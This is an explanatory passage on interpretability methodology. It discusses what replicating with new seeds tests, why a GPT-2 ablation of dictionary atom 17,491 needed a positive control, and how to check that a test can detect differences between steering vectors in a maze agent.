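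Repeating an analysis with new seeds can mean several things. New prompts test whether a ranking depends on the sample, a retrained dictionary tests whether the atom depends on the dictionary's starting point, and a retrained network tests whether the finding applies beyond one network. Moghadasi and Ghaderi changed only the prompts.

The GPT-2 ablation lacked a positive control, which checks whether an experiment can detect the kind of effect it is looking for. One such control would be to remove the average difference between keys prompts and book prompts from the state. If accuracy recovered, then an edit along one direction can repair the failures, and the poor result for atom 17,491 would count against that atom. If accuracy stayed near 7%, the experiment might be unable to detect the contribution of any single direction.

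The same precaution applies to claims that two steering vectors are equally good. Before concluding this, a researcher can weaken one vector by a known amount and check that the test detects the loss. In the maze, steering by −2a changes the score from 1 to −1, and a vector 20% shorter changes it to −0.6. The agent turns left in both cases, so a test that records only the turn would miss the difference.
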